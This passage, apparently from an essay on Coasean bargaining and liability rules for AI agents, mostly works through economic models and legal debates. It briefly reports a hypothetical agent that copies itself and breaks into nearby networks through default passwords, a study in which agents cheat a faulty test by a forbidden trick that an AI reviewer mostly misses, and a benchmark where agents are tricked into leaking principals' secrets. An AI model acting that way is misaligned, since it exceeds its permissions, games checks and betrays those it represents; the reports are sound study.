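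The games in *CoopEval* also remove several of the costs in the earlier table. They have only two or three players, everyone knows all the payoffs, and collecting a payment costs nothing. Scheid and colleagues' proof does not assume known payoffs, but it still assumes that offers are free and binding. None of these studies requires an agent to work out from its principal's records what another firm's queries cost the principal, and then to bargain with a firm that may keep sending them regardless.

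## Bargaining when each side hides what it values

Even if AI agents removed every bargaining cost discussed so far, so that firms A and B could agree on a price in a second and enforce it for free, they could still miss deals that would benefit both, because each has private information. Most of the examples have assumed that each firm knows what fast querying is worth to the other. In practice, A knows its own gain and B knows its own harm, and each can profit by misleading the other.

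Suppose that A's gain from a day of full-speed querying is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and that the same is true of the harm to B, independently of A's gain. Both firms know these odds, but each morning each firm knows only its own figure. B can veto the querying.

### Why each side misstates its value

A trusted broker could ask both firms for their figures in confidence. If A's gain is higher than B's harm, the broker would let A's agent query at full speed and set a price halfway between the two figures. If both firms answered honestly, every worthwhile deal would go through.

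Suppose the harm is 60 one day and A always answers honestly. If B is honest too, it has a 40% chance of a deal and earns an average of 10 per deal, so it can expect 4. If B says the harm is 70, its chance of a deal falls to 30%, but it earns an average of 17.5 per deal and can expect 5.25. B loses only the deals in which A's gain is between 60 and 70, which would have earned it at most 5 each. A has the same kind of reason to understate its gain.

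When both firms do this, some good deals fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, describe how two rational bargainers would behave under the broker's rule. B asks for 25 plus two-thirds of its harm, and A offers 8.3 plus two-thirds of its gain. If the harm is 60 and the gain is 100, B asks for 65, A offers 75, and the price is 70. If the gain is only 80, A offers about 62, so there is no deal and the firms lose the 20 they would have gained together. The firms agree only when the gain exceeds the harm by at least 25. A never offers more than 75, so there is also no deal on days when the harm is above 75.

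Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure fully solves the problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller. Here A is the buyer, because it wants B's permission. Each knows only its own value. The two values are independent and drawn from continuous ranges that overlap, so the parties cannot be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. Both care only about their average profit, either may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, every bargaining procedure will sometimes fail to produce a deal when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, or sometimes produce one when it is not.

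The proof works because a broker could imitate any negotiation, however many offers it involved, by asking both sides for their values and working out what each would have done. So if no broker can, without a subsidy, arrange exactly the deals where the gain exceeds the harm and give both sides a reason to be honest, no negotiation can either. One way to make honesty worthwhile is to charge A exactly B's harm and pay B the whole of A's gain, because neither firm's answer then affects its own price. But with a gain of 100 and a harm of 60, the broker would collect 60 and pay out 100. The broker would lose an average of 16.7 a day, as much as all the deals are worth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough. The result also applies to software that exchanges a thousand offers a second, because the broker could imitate that negotiation too.

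### What hidden values cost

The table compares several rules in the 0-to-100 case. The surplus is A's gain minus B's harm on days when A queries at full speed, and zero on other days. Each figure in the last column is the product of the figures in the two columns before it.

| Rule | When A queries at full speed | Share of days | Average surplus on those days | Average surplus over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
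| Ideal | When the gain exceeds the harm | 50% | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Veto, best possible bargaining | When the gain exceeds the harm by at least 25 | 28.1% | 50 | 14.1 |
| Veto, one take-it-or-leave-it offer by A | When the gain is more than twice the harm | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Damages of 50, no bargaining | When the gain exceeds 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Damages equal to the true harm, which A knows in advance | When the gain exceeds the harm | 50% | 33.3 | 16.7 |

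In the ideal case, the gain exceeds the harm on half of all days, and two numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 differ by a third of the range on average.

For the best possible bargaining, every combination of gain and harm can be plotted as a point in a square. The combinations with a gap of at least 25 fill a triangle whose two equal sides are three-quarters as long as the square's, so they make up 0.75 × 0.75 ÷ 2, or 28.1%, of the square. Their average gap is 25 plus a third of 75, which is 50.

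If A can make only one offer, it does best to offer half its gain. With a gain of 80, it offers 40, and B accepts if the harm is below 40. A higher offer would succeed more often but leave A less each time. A's offers average 25, so B accepts on 25% of days. On those days the gain averages 66.7 and the harm averages 16.7.

If damages are fixed at 50, A doesn't need to know anything about B. It queries at full speed when its gain is above 50, and on those days its gain averages 75 and the harm averages 50. A court that knows only the average harm therefore does as well as this simple kind of bargaining. If the court charges the true harm, the result is ideal, but only if A knows the figure before it acts. If A finds out afterwards, it expects to owe the average of 50, so it behaves as it would under fixed damages and the surplus is again 12.5.

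The size of the loss depends on the odds. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the two values are independent, the best possible scheme always achieves at least half of the ideal surplus, and in some cases barely more than half. In the 0-to-100 case it achieves 84%. But someone has to know the odds to find the best scheme, and real negotiators may use a worse scheme.

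Some agents may be able to avoid the theorem's conditions. If the harm could only be 25 or 100 and the gain only 0 or 75, a fixed price of 50 would produce every worthwhile deal. The firms could also sign a year's contract before either knew its daily figures. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work showing that full efficiency is possible without a subsidy if the parties must take part even on days when they expect to lose. A platform could make such a contract a condition of access. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, but this is unlikely to help firms bargaining over small daily sums.

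### A right divided between the two sides

In *Solomonic Bargaining*, Ayres and Talley (1995) count private information as a transaction cost and argue that the law can reduce it by dividing a right between the parties. In one of their examples, Smith owns land that would be most valuable as a shopping mall, but the land passes to Jones if anyone uses it for anything except a horse-buggy factory. One must buy the other out before anyone can build the mall. If Smith offers too little, Jones can propose to buy Smith's interest at that price instead. Because Smith may end up as either buyer or seller, she has less reason to name a misleading price.

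Damages fixed at 50 divide a right in a similar way, because B holds it but A can take it for 50. If the harm is 30, B would like to sell A permission for less than 50. If the harm is 80, B would like to pay A not to query at full speed. The deal B proposes reveals whether the harm is above or below 50. Under a veto, B can only sell, so it always has a reason to exaggerate the harm. Ayres and Talley concluded that liability rules could lead to more and better deals than property rules.

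Kaplow and Shavell replied in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?* that damages probably do better because they produce higher welfare even without bargaining, though they called this a guess. Suppose that welfare without bargaining is 90 under damages and 70 under a property rule, and that perfect bargaining would raise both to 100. If the parties make half of the possible improvements, welfare rises to 95 under damages and 85 under the property rule. Damages still do better, even though bargaining adds only 5 under damages and 15 under the property rule.

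In their rejoinder, *Distinguishing between Consensual and Nonconsensual Advantages of Liability Rules*, Ayres and Talley conceded that their original numerical example had not separated the two effects. They claimed only that liability rules might help people bargain, which they said was enough to refute Richard Posner's view that property rules are always more efficient when transaction costs are low.

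Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, later worked out the best bargaining scheme for every level of damages, using the same even odds as the example here. The best level is 50, the average harm. If the gain and the harm are on opposite sides of 50, A makes the right choice without a deal. The firms need to bargain only when both figures are below 50 or both are above it, and the range of each figure is then half as wide. Under the best bargaining scheme, they then make every deal worth at least 12.5, whereas under a veto the minimum is 25. For instance, if the gain is 45 and the harm is 30, the firms would miss the deal under a veto but make it under damages of 50. The average surplus is 16.0, compared with 14.1 under the veto.

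These figures support Kaplow and Shavell's explanation, at least in this case. Bargaining raises the surplus from 0 to 14.1 under the veto and from 12.5 to 16.0 under damages of 50. Each increase is 84% of the possible improvement under that rule, so the final surplus is higher under damages because it was higher before bargaining.

### How much the court has to know

Krier and Schwab doubt that courts know even the average harm. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, a harm is equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $1,500, and a court would award the average, $1,000. Krier and Schwab ask how the judge would learn the three amounts, let alone their odds. A judge also faces the same hidden values as the bargainers. If the evidence is good enough for a judge, the parties could perhaps have used it to make a deal themselves.

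Segal and Whinston calculate how far a court can err in setting damages before a veto would be better. With the best possible bargaining, damages do better than a veto if the court sets them anywhere between about 28 and 72. At 84, the average surplus is only about 13.4, so the veto would be better. By contrast, Kaplow and Shavell's result for parties who cannot bargain implies that any figure between 0 and 100 does better than a veto in this example.

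Damages that are too high give B something to lose by making a deal. Suppose damages are 95 and the harm is 10. Without a deal, there is still a 5% chance that A's gain exceeds 95, in which case B collects 95 for a loss of 10. That chance is worth about 4 to B, so B will not accept a deal that earns it less. This leaves less of the surplus to reward honest answers.

The doubt about whether courts can estimate harm accurately is therefore serious for rare harms, where an estimate might easily be 30 or 40 too high. It is less serious when the same kind of delay happens thousands of times, because a court or platform could estimate the average harm from a sample of cases.

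More precise damages can also make bargaining worse. Ayres and Talley warn courts against tailoring damages to each victim when only the victim knows how large they will be. Suppose A gains 60 and B loses 90, but A expects to owe about 50 and goes ahead. If the court will later award B the full 90, B has no reason to stop A, and the firms together lose 30. If damages were fixed at 50, B would still lose 40, so it would offer to pay A to slow down.

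### Bidding in turn

Ayres and Balkin propose another way to deal with hidden values, which is to let each side retake a right at a higher price. In the 0-to-100 case, suppose A may take the right to a day's fast querying by paying B 44.4, and B may then take it back by paying A 66.7. B does so if the harm is above 66.7. Knowing this, A takes the right if its gain is above 33.3.

A therefore queries at full speed when its gain is above 33.3 and the harm is below 66.7. This happens on four days in nine (two-thirds times two-thirds). On those days the gain averages 66.7 and the harm 33.3, so the average surplus over all days is 4/9 × 33.3, or 14.8. The second round has raised the surplus from 12.5 to 14.8 without any negotiation, slightly more than the best possible bargaining achieves under a veto.

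Kaplow and Shavell object that nobody can take back pollution that has already happened. Ayres and Balkin reply that the bidding could cover future harm. A court could lift an injunction when the polluter pays, then restore it when the victims pay. A and B could bid each morning for that day's right, and their agents could finish the bidding in seconds. Someone would still have to set the prices, though, and A could still profit by taking a right it will not keep, as firm C did with the block of computing time. Even if A would gain only 40 from using the right, it still pays 44.4 to take it, because there is a one-in-three chance that B will pay 66.7 to recover it.

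### What agents could prove to each other

The firms lose these deals because neither can check what the other says. If B could prove that the harm was 60, A could offer slightly more than 60 whenever its gain was higher, and B would accept. The surplus under a veto would then be close to the ideal 16.7. Proof from one side is enough, as long as the other side makes a single final offer.

Secure hardware can let a firm share information it would not otherwise reveal. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor's agent show the invention to an investor's agent inside one, where the two then negotiate. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything, so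 the investor cannot reject the deal and use the idea anyway.

Such hardware can be broken into, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers. Suppose each provider that joins a plot has a 50% chance of triggering detection, after which every provider in the plot pays a $1 million penalty. By their formula, one provider could safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million, but if three had to conspire to recover it, the secret could be worth up to $21 million. The agents may also make mistakes, and a spending limit for the buyer and a minimum price for the seller can limit the damage.

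This solves a different problem from the one A and B have. The investor's agent can inspect an invention and judge what it is worth, but the harm to B depends on B's business. If B enters a harm of 80 when the truth is 60, the hardware keeps that figure secret but does not verify it. A secure computer that collects both firms' figures and sets a price acts as a broker, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies.

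To prove its harm, B would need evidence that it could not easily invent, such as the service operator's signed record of delays and customer contracts with penalties for late delivery. A cryptographic proof could show that these documents imply a loss of 60 without revealing who the customers are, but it could not rule out that B had omitted something, such as a spare copy of the data that would have reduced the loss. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about sellers' agents that promise not to exploit what they know about buyers. Verifiable evidence can distinguish a real promise from an empty one, but only within a clearly defined boundary.

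Readable code has the same limit. If B lets A inspect its agent's program, A can see that the program does not inflate the harm, but a manager may have inflated the figure before entering it. B could also use readable code to prove that its agent will make one demand and reject anything less. B's best demand would then be 50 plus half its harm. B's average profit would be 8.3 a day, compared with 7.0 under the best possible scheme, but the joint surplus would fall from 14.1 to 12.5.

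### Why an agent might keep its value secret

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know the limit to decide when to walk away. If the seller's agent learns it, the seller can ask for nearly $1,000.

In the 0-to-100 case, disclosure would help most firms but not those with the most to gain from a deal. Suppose both firms could prove their figures and would then split the surplus equally. When A's gain is 50, it could expect 6.3 with disclosure and 3.1 under the broker's rule if both sides shade their figures. When its gain is 100, it could expect 25 with disclosure and 28.1 without. A would prefer secrecy whenever its gain was above about 85.

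Secrecy might not protect A for long, however. If A proved its gain whenever it was low, B would conclude from A's silence that the gain was high, and raise its price. A would then want to prove any gain below what B had assumed, and this would repeat until only the highest gains remained hidden. But A may also stay silent because the proof would expose its business plans or weaken its position in later negotiations. B cannot tell why A is silent, so some information is likely to stay private even if it is easy to prove.

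Experiments suggest that disclosure can lead to more deals but make them less equal. Erdogan and colleagues had ten recent AI models bargain with copies of themselves. In one game, a buyer and a seller had four messages in which to agree on a price. GPT-5.1 agents agreed 70% of the time when each knew its own value and that a worthwhile price existed. When they also knew each other's exact values, the rate rose to 93.3%. But the average score for completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is an equal split and 0 means that one side takes everything. With only two messages and full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they could only respond to one. An agent that expected only to respond to an offer would therefore have a strong reason to keep its value secret.

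Disclosure can also prevent deals. In another experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how everyone's values ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values. With exact values, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so fewer prices were compatible. The researchers supplied the true values in all these games, so the results show what agents do with reliable information but not whether they would choose to provide it.

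An agent may also reveal a value that its principal wanted to keep secret. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests negotiating agents against opponents that use deception and hidden instructions, and warns that reaching an agreement does not show that an agent represented its principal faithfully. If B's agent can be tricked into disclosing the lowest price B would accept, B may prefer not to tell the agent that price, even though the agent then cannot tell which offers to accept.

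Unlike a bargaining partner, a court can order a firm to produce its records. Under a veto, B has a reason to withhold records showing that the harm is low, since they would weaken its bargaining position. If a court will measure the harm accurately and award exactly that amount, B loses nothing by telling A the true figure in advance. A would then query at full speed only when its gain exceeded the harm, and the surplus would reach the ideal 16.7.

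## Harms with many victims, hold-outs and threats

Suppose now that 50 firms, rather than just one, can each veto firm A's full-speed querying. A gains 150 a day from the querying, and the delay it causes costs each of the other firms 2 a day. The total harm is 100, so a deal that allows the querying creates a net gain of 50. If A pays each firm 2.50, they all gain and A keeps 25. But if each firm demands 4, A would have to pay 200, which is more than it gains, and the deal fails.

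A deal that needs every firm's consent can fail even if nearly all of them are reasonable. If each firm independently has a 98% chance of accepting a fair offer, all 50 accept only about 36% of the time. With the 600 firms in the earlier example, the chance would be about 1 in 180,000.

A firm can also hold out on purpose. Suppose 49 firms have agreed to take 2.50 each if everyone signs. The last firm can ask for up to 27.50 before A would rather give up, so every firm would like to be last. But they may all lose by holding out. Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022), in *Collective Hold-Up*, study a buyer who bargains with the members of a group one after another. When the buyer is willing to pay a lot, giving the members a stronger bargaining position causes delay and leaves them worse off.

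Large numbers of parties don't always prevent trade. Medema and Zerbe report that bargaining approaches the result of a competitive market when many parties hold a right and many want it. A haulier that needs a port slot can go to another holder if the first asks too much. A can't do this because it needs the consent of all 50 firms.

### When talk is free

Faster communication doesn't remove the problem. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that everyone must agree to, where each person's gain or loss is private and unrelated to the others'. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls to zero as the number of people grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

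Suppose the harm to each of the 50 firms is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 4, and only the firm knows its own harm. The total still averages 100 and almost never exceeds 150. A firm that loses 1 can claim to lose 4. This lie might well prevent a deal if there were only two victims, but with 50, one firm's answer hardly affects the total, so the firm risks little by exaggerating. If A spent its whole gain on offering 3 to every firm, the chance that all 50 would accept would be less than one in a million. Even the best possible procedure would produce a deal only about 0.3% of the time. With 10 victims and a gain of 30, it would do so about a fifth of the time.

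The theorem's assumption that losses are unrelated often fails on a shared service, where one slow hour hurts everybody. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that a mediator can then learn something about each victim from the others' reports. In his simplest scheme, a victim that reports a high loss receives money only if all the others report high losses too. A victim with a low loss thinks this unlikely, so it has little reason to lie. With enough victims, the mediator can approve the project whenever it is worthwhile.

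Few firms would accept such terms, though. Suppose every number of badly affected firms from 0 to 50 is equally likely, and the querying always goes ahead. A badly affected firm would then receive money only about 4% of the time, so the payment would have to be about 25 times its loss. It would be simpler to have the operator measure the delay and base compensation on its records, but that would be a form of damages.

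### Waiting for others to pay

Now suppose that A has the right to continue and that the delay costs each firm 4, or 200 in total. The querying should stop. The 50 firms could pay A 150, or 3 each, and all be better off. But if A slows down, a firm benefits whether or not it paid.

Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that victims exaggerate their harm when they can demand compensation and understate it when they have to pay. He proposes splitting the right. A could query at up to, say, half speed without permission, but would need the other firms' consent to go faster. As with Ayres and Talley's divided rights, a firm that might end up on either side of the deal has less reason to lie. Neeman proves that in some cases a suitable split makes fully efficient voluntary bargaining possible. In others, a mediator has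 to force some parties to accept the result, but needs only a little coercion to do so. The best split depends on the parties' gains and losses, but a range of splits will usually work, so lawmakers could set one for each broad type of conflict.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, find that people may fail to cooperate even when those who take part can bargain at no cost. In their model, each person first decides whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. At least 38 of the 50 firms have to join, because 37 firms lose only 148 between them and would not pay A 150. A firm gains about 0.05 by joining when 37 others have joined, since it pays 3.95 to avoid a loss of 4, but it does better by staying out once 38 others have joined.

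So exactly 38 firms might join and pay A to stop, while the other 12 benefit for free. But a participation cost of 0.06 would be enough to undo this. Dixit and Olson likewise find that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome. Nothing determines which 38 firms should pay, either. If all the firms decide independently and with the same probability of joining, each joins only about 4% of the time, and the querying practically never stops.

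Software could collect pledges that take effect only if all 50 firms sign. As long as the firms kept to that condition, none could benefit without paying. But if one firm refused, the other 49 would still gain by paying A themselves, so a firm might refuse and wait for them to make a deal without it. The signers could program their agents never to reopen the talks, but then a single faulty agent could block the deal for good.

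Hold-outs can be a problem even when those who don't pay can be excluded. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give the example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of a good cable, each gains 8. If one family refuses to contribute, the other buys a poor cable and later sells the first family access for 10. The family that refused gains 10 and the buyer gains 5, so together they gain 1 less than with the good cable. The example depends on a family being able to ignore offers until the other has bought the cable. People may find that hard, but an agent's owner can program the agent not to answer.

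Experiments with people are more encouraging. Hong and Lim's *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's model in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when they were larger. Letting people talk beforehand made little difference. Medema and Zerbe describe over 500 earlier laboratory bargains, in groups of up to 20, of which 92% ended efficiently. In the 20-person groups, where 19 people had to deal with one, every bargain ended efficiently because the 19 organised themselves and chose representatives. But these were students playing for a few dollars, and many accepted less than they could have taken without a deal. Agents told to maximise profit may be less willing to do that.

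### An agent for every worker

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines the idea that every worker could have an AI agent to bargain over automation. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the laid-off workers then spend less, and all the firms in the market share the lost sales. The harm that leads firms to automate too much is therefore the harm each automating firm does to the others.

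Let *s* be the saving from automating a task, *ℓ* the spending lost as a result, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Each firm counts only its own share of the lost spending, so it automates a share of its tasks equal to

(*s* − *ℓ* ÷ *N*) ÷ *k*,

although the firms' joint profit is highest at (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*. In one of the paper's illustrations there are seven firms, *k* is 1, the saving is 70% of the wage and the lost spending is 35%. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but all would earn more if they stopped at 35%.

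Suppose the workers' agents negotiate severance pay of 20% of the wage for each automated task. Automation becomes less profitable, and laid-off workers have more to spend. The gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 21. It closes only if severance replaces all the lost income, which in this example would use up the entire saving from automation. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers leaves out the rival firms that lose sales. The rivals' remaining workers cannot make up for this omission, because they still receive their wages and have no claim to negotiate over.

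To see whether the firms could make a deal among themselves, we can apply the paper's formulas to the same example. This gives the following profits per task, as a percentage of the wage and compared with no automation.

| Agreement | Firms in the agreement | Firms outside it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.6 |
| Six of the seven firms | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| All seven firms | 6.1 | – |

All seven do better with a full agreement than with none, but each would do better still if the other six held back and it did not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a firm gains by breaking a promise to hold back, that rivals cannot verify how much it has automated, and that automation is hard to reverse. They conclude that the obstacle is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs".

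This conclusion depends partly on the definition of transaction costs. By their own formula, an agreement that bound all seven firms would solve the problem, and the cost of enforcing an agreement usually counts as a transaction cost. But even if enforcement were free, firms would still have an incentive to stay out.

Of the six remedies the paper compares, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be 30% of the wage, which is the part of the lost spending that falls on other firms. Retraining workers and giving them shares in their firms would only partly correct it. The tax is justified only if laid-off workers earn less than before. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

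One firm can't normally sue another for lost sales, so the paper doesn't show how the law should treat an agent that damages another firm's data. Its reasoning applies more closely to congestion. If 50 firms' agents all slow a shared service, each firm bears only about a fiftieth of the delay it causes, so it sends too many requests. But the service's operator can require every firm to pay for access, so a platform charge might work where a voluntary agreement would not. The argument is much weaker for a single dispute between two firms.

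### Pooled offers

Krier expects agents to overcome the problem of numbers by forming coalitions almost instantly. If a factory wanted to pollute more, for example, the agents of 10,000 residents could jointly name one price. Speed alone would not solve the problems raised by Mailath and Postlewaite or by Dixit and Olson, but Krier also proposes rules against hold-outs.

One is a bargaining club for homeowners whose street a developer wants to build on. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same "common clearing price". Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because a higher figure only raises the risk that the deal fails.

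This is true only if a member's own figure cannot affect the price. If every member must receive at least what they asked for, the highest figure sets the price for all. Suppose again that 50 firms lose 2 each and A gains 150. Each firm receives 2 if all are honest, but 2.90 if one of them claims to lose 2.90. When losses are unequal, the total payment can also far exceed the total harm. If 49 firms lose 1 each and one loses 6, the total harm is 55, but a common price of 6 would cost A 300.

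The club could avoid this by voting on a price that A has proposed, which would give each firm good reason to vote honestly. If losses range from 0 to 4 as before and A offers every firm 2.50, a simple majority would approve about 95% of the time. But on average more than a third of the firms would lose more than 2.50. Krier wants the group to speak with one voice "without surrendering property rights", but the outvoted firms do surrender theirs, because the vote works for them as a liability rule with a price set by A and the majority.

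Krier would also require any coalition that vetoes a project to compensate those who lose from the veto. If the 50 firms blocked A's querying, they would owe A its lost gain. This is in effect the rule under which victims can stop an injurer only by paying a set price. Somebody would have to measure A's gain, and A would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

### Prices that the holders set themselves

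Krier's other guard against absurd demands is a Harberger tax. The holder of a right states its price and regularly pays a percentage of that price as tax. In the usual form, anyone may take the right by paying the stated price. This form is a liability rule because the holder cannot refuse, but the holder sets the price instead of a court.

In the earlier case, only firm B has a veto, and A's gain is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. B knows its own harm but not A's gain. Each morning, B posts a price for that day's querying.

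| Harm to B | Price B posts without a tax | Price B posts with a 40% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 75 |

When the harm is 60, the 40% tax makes an honest price B's best choice. At a price of 60, A buys on 40% of days. If B raised the price by 1, it would expect to receive about 0.40 more from A but pay 0.40 more in tax. At any higher price, A would buy less often and the extra tax would outweigh the extra income.

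The same rate is too low to stop B from overstating a harm of 20, and so high that B understates a harm of 90. To get the true figure each time, the authority would have to set the tax rate equal to the chance that A buys at that figure, so it would need to know the harm already. Even so, if the harm is also equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, a 40% tax raises the average surplus from 12.5 to 15.5, while the best voluntary bargaining achieves only 14.1. The tax can do better than bargaining because B has to pay it.

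B may reasonably resent the tax, because when the harm is 60 it pays 24 a day for protection against harm that somebody else causes. The authority could return the revenue to all firms in equal shares, which would not distort their prices. But a firm short of cash might still post a low price to save tax and then lose a right it badly needed.

Posted prices are most useful with many victims, because A only has to add them up. Suppose 50 firms would each lose 2 a day, and A's daily gain is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 300. Without a tax, each firm would post about 5.90, and A could afford to buy on only about one day in 75. With a tax of two-thirds of the posted price, each would post 2, and A would buy exactly when its gain exceeded the total harm of 100, which is two days in three. But the tax rate has to be about right, and each firm would pay 1.33 a day to protect itself from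 a loss of 2. The tax would make sense for large, recurring conflicts on a platform that could set the rate from past data, but not for rare harms, where nobody would know what rate to charge.

### Threats and multiplied agents

If A has the right to continue, it can also profit by threatening harm. Suppose full-speed querying would gain A nothing but cost B 60. A can start querying and offer to stop for 50. Medema and Zerbe describe two versions of this objection to Coase. Existing polluters may threaten to pollute more, and newcomers may threaten to start polluting, to be paid not to. The law professor Robert Cooter adds that free communication may even make agreement less likely, because it makes threats easier to send.

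AI agents make this kind of extortion cheaper. Opening a smelly factory next door to extort money from a neighbour takes land and equipment, but one person could launch a thousand agents in an afternoon. Owners may also do the reverse and send agents to a service to collect payment for being delayed, a problem already familiar from the strong version of the Coase theorem. The table lists these two groups as sham injurers and sham victims, on the assumption that courts can identify them and collect what they owe.

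| Rule | What a sham injurer can gain | What a sham victim can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's veto | Nothing, because it needs permission to do harm | A payment for its consent |
| Victim's right to damages | Nothing, because it must pay for the harm | Nothing if the court awards only its real loss |
| Injurer may continue unless bought off | A payment of up to the victim's loss | Nothing |
| Injurer may continue unless victim pays set price | Nothing if the court bases the price on its real gain | Nothing |

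The two liability rules discourage threats only if courts base payments on the individual case rather than on averages. If damages equal the average harm of 60, an owner who places an agent where it will lose 10 makes a profit of 50. If B must pay the average gain of 50 to stop an injurer, somebody who gains nothing from the querying can collect 50. Averages work well for honest parties, but they also let people profit by creating new cases. Sham victims and sham injurers can't collect anything if the state taxes or bans the act instead.

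The economist Harold Demsetz replied that competition would drive the price of such threats to zero. As with the reserved block of computing time, paying off one firm would not stop others from making the same threat, so B has no reason to pay. This should protect B from people who would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, but it also prevents useful deals. Suppose many firms would each gain 5 from querying that costs B 60. B would pay one of them 10 to stop if that ended the harm, but others would take its place, so B pays nobody and the harm continues.

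Verified identity would help by tying agents to their principals. B could then pay A once for a promise that covers all of A's agents, and a thousand copies with one owner would count as one victim with one veto. But verification would do little against an owner who could cheaply set up new companies, and it would not stop a known firm from making threats.

A known firm can also inflate the baseline used to calculate what others pay it to cut back. If B pays A for each request it cuts from the previous month's total, A has a reason to send useless requests one month and be paid to drop them the next. The operator could prevent this by auctioning the rights to a fixed number of requests per hour. An owner who wanted to threaten B with heavy traffic would first have to buy the rights to send it, and creating a thousand new agents would not give the owner any more rights.

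## Tracing, measuring and collecting for harm afterwards

Damages deter harm only if the victim notices the harm, traces it to somebody, puts a figure on it and collects the money. With a veto, firm B doesn't have to value the harm or collect for it, but it still has to notice when an agent ignores its refusal. It also has to know whose agent it is dealing with before it can bargain with the agent or ask a court to stop it.

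### Noticing the harm

Some harm done by AI agents looks like ordinary bad luck. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives. The agents had used default passwords to get onto nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. The neighbours might have noticed only a slower connection.

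Automated checks can miss harm too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed and only a trick forbidden by the instructions could pass. A system that accepted whatever passed the tests therefore accepted the cheats. Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A second agent can catch what a simple check misses, at least if the rule is clear and the reviewer can see all the work, but B's agent can rarely see inside A's.

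Noticing is easiest at a boundary, where a system that blocks an intruder can record the attempt at the same moment.

### Tracing it through a chain of firms

Suppose a retailer has 500 boxes of tea, and an employee asks the retailer's coordinating agent to update a stock database that suppliers also use. The coordinator, built by one company, picks an agent from a second company, and that agent passes part of the work to an agent from a third. The final entry is 5,000 boxes. Firm B, a supplier, relies on this entry, cancels a delivery and loses 60.

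| Step | What happened | Evidence B would need |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to coordinator | The employee asks for an update | The instruction, which the retailer probably has |
| Coordinator to second agent | The coordinator sends "500 boxes" | Which agent it chose and what it sent |
| Second agent to third agent | The second agent sends "500", without the unit | The message with the missing word |
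| Third agent to database | The third agent assumes cases of ten and enters 5,000 boxes | Which program used the retailer's account |

The database records only that the entry came from the retailer's account. Unless someone logged the messages between the agents, nobody can show how the mistake arose.

In a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that liability law is not ready for chains like this. Most systems do not log what passes between agents, and a firm may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Product liability has rules for component parts, but they assume that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas here the coordinator chose them while it was running. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy does not settle how the three companies should divide the damages.

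Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that judges could divide liability according to each provider's contribution to the harm, but dislike this because contributions are hard to estimate. When judges cannot separate the causes, they turn to joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one provider. If a system is too opaque to examine, judges may also infer carelessness from the harm itself.

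B is therefore in a better position than the missing evidence suggests, because it needs only one defendant that can pay, and the account already identifies the retailer. The logs matter more to the retailer, which will want to recover the money from whichever company's agent made the mistake. If it cannot, the companies behind the second and third agents lose nothing and have little reason to improve them. Gabison and Xian make the same objection to imposing liability only for the coordinating agent.

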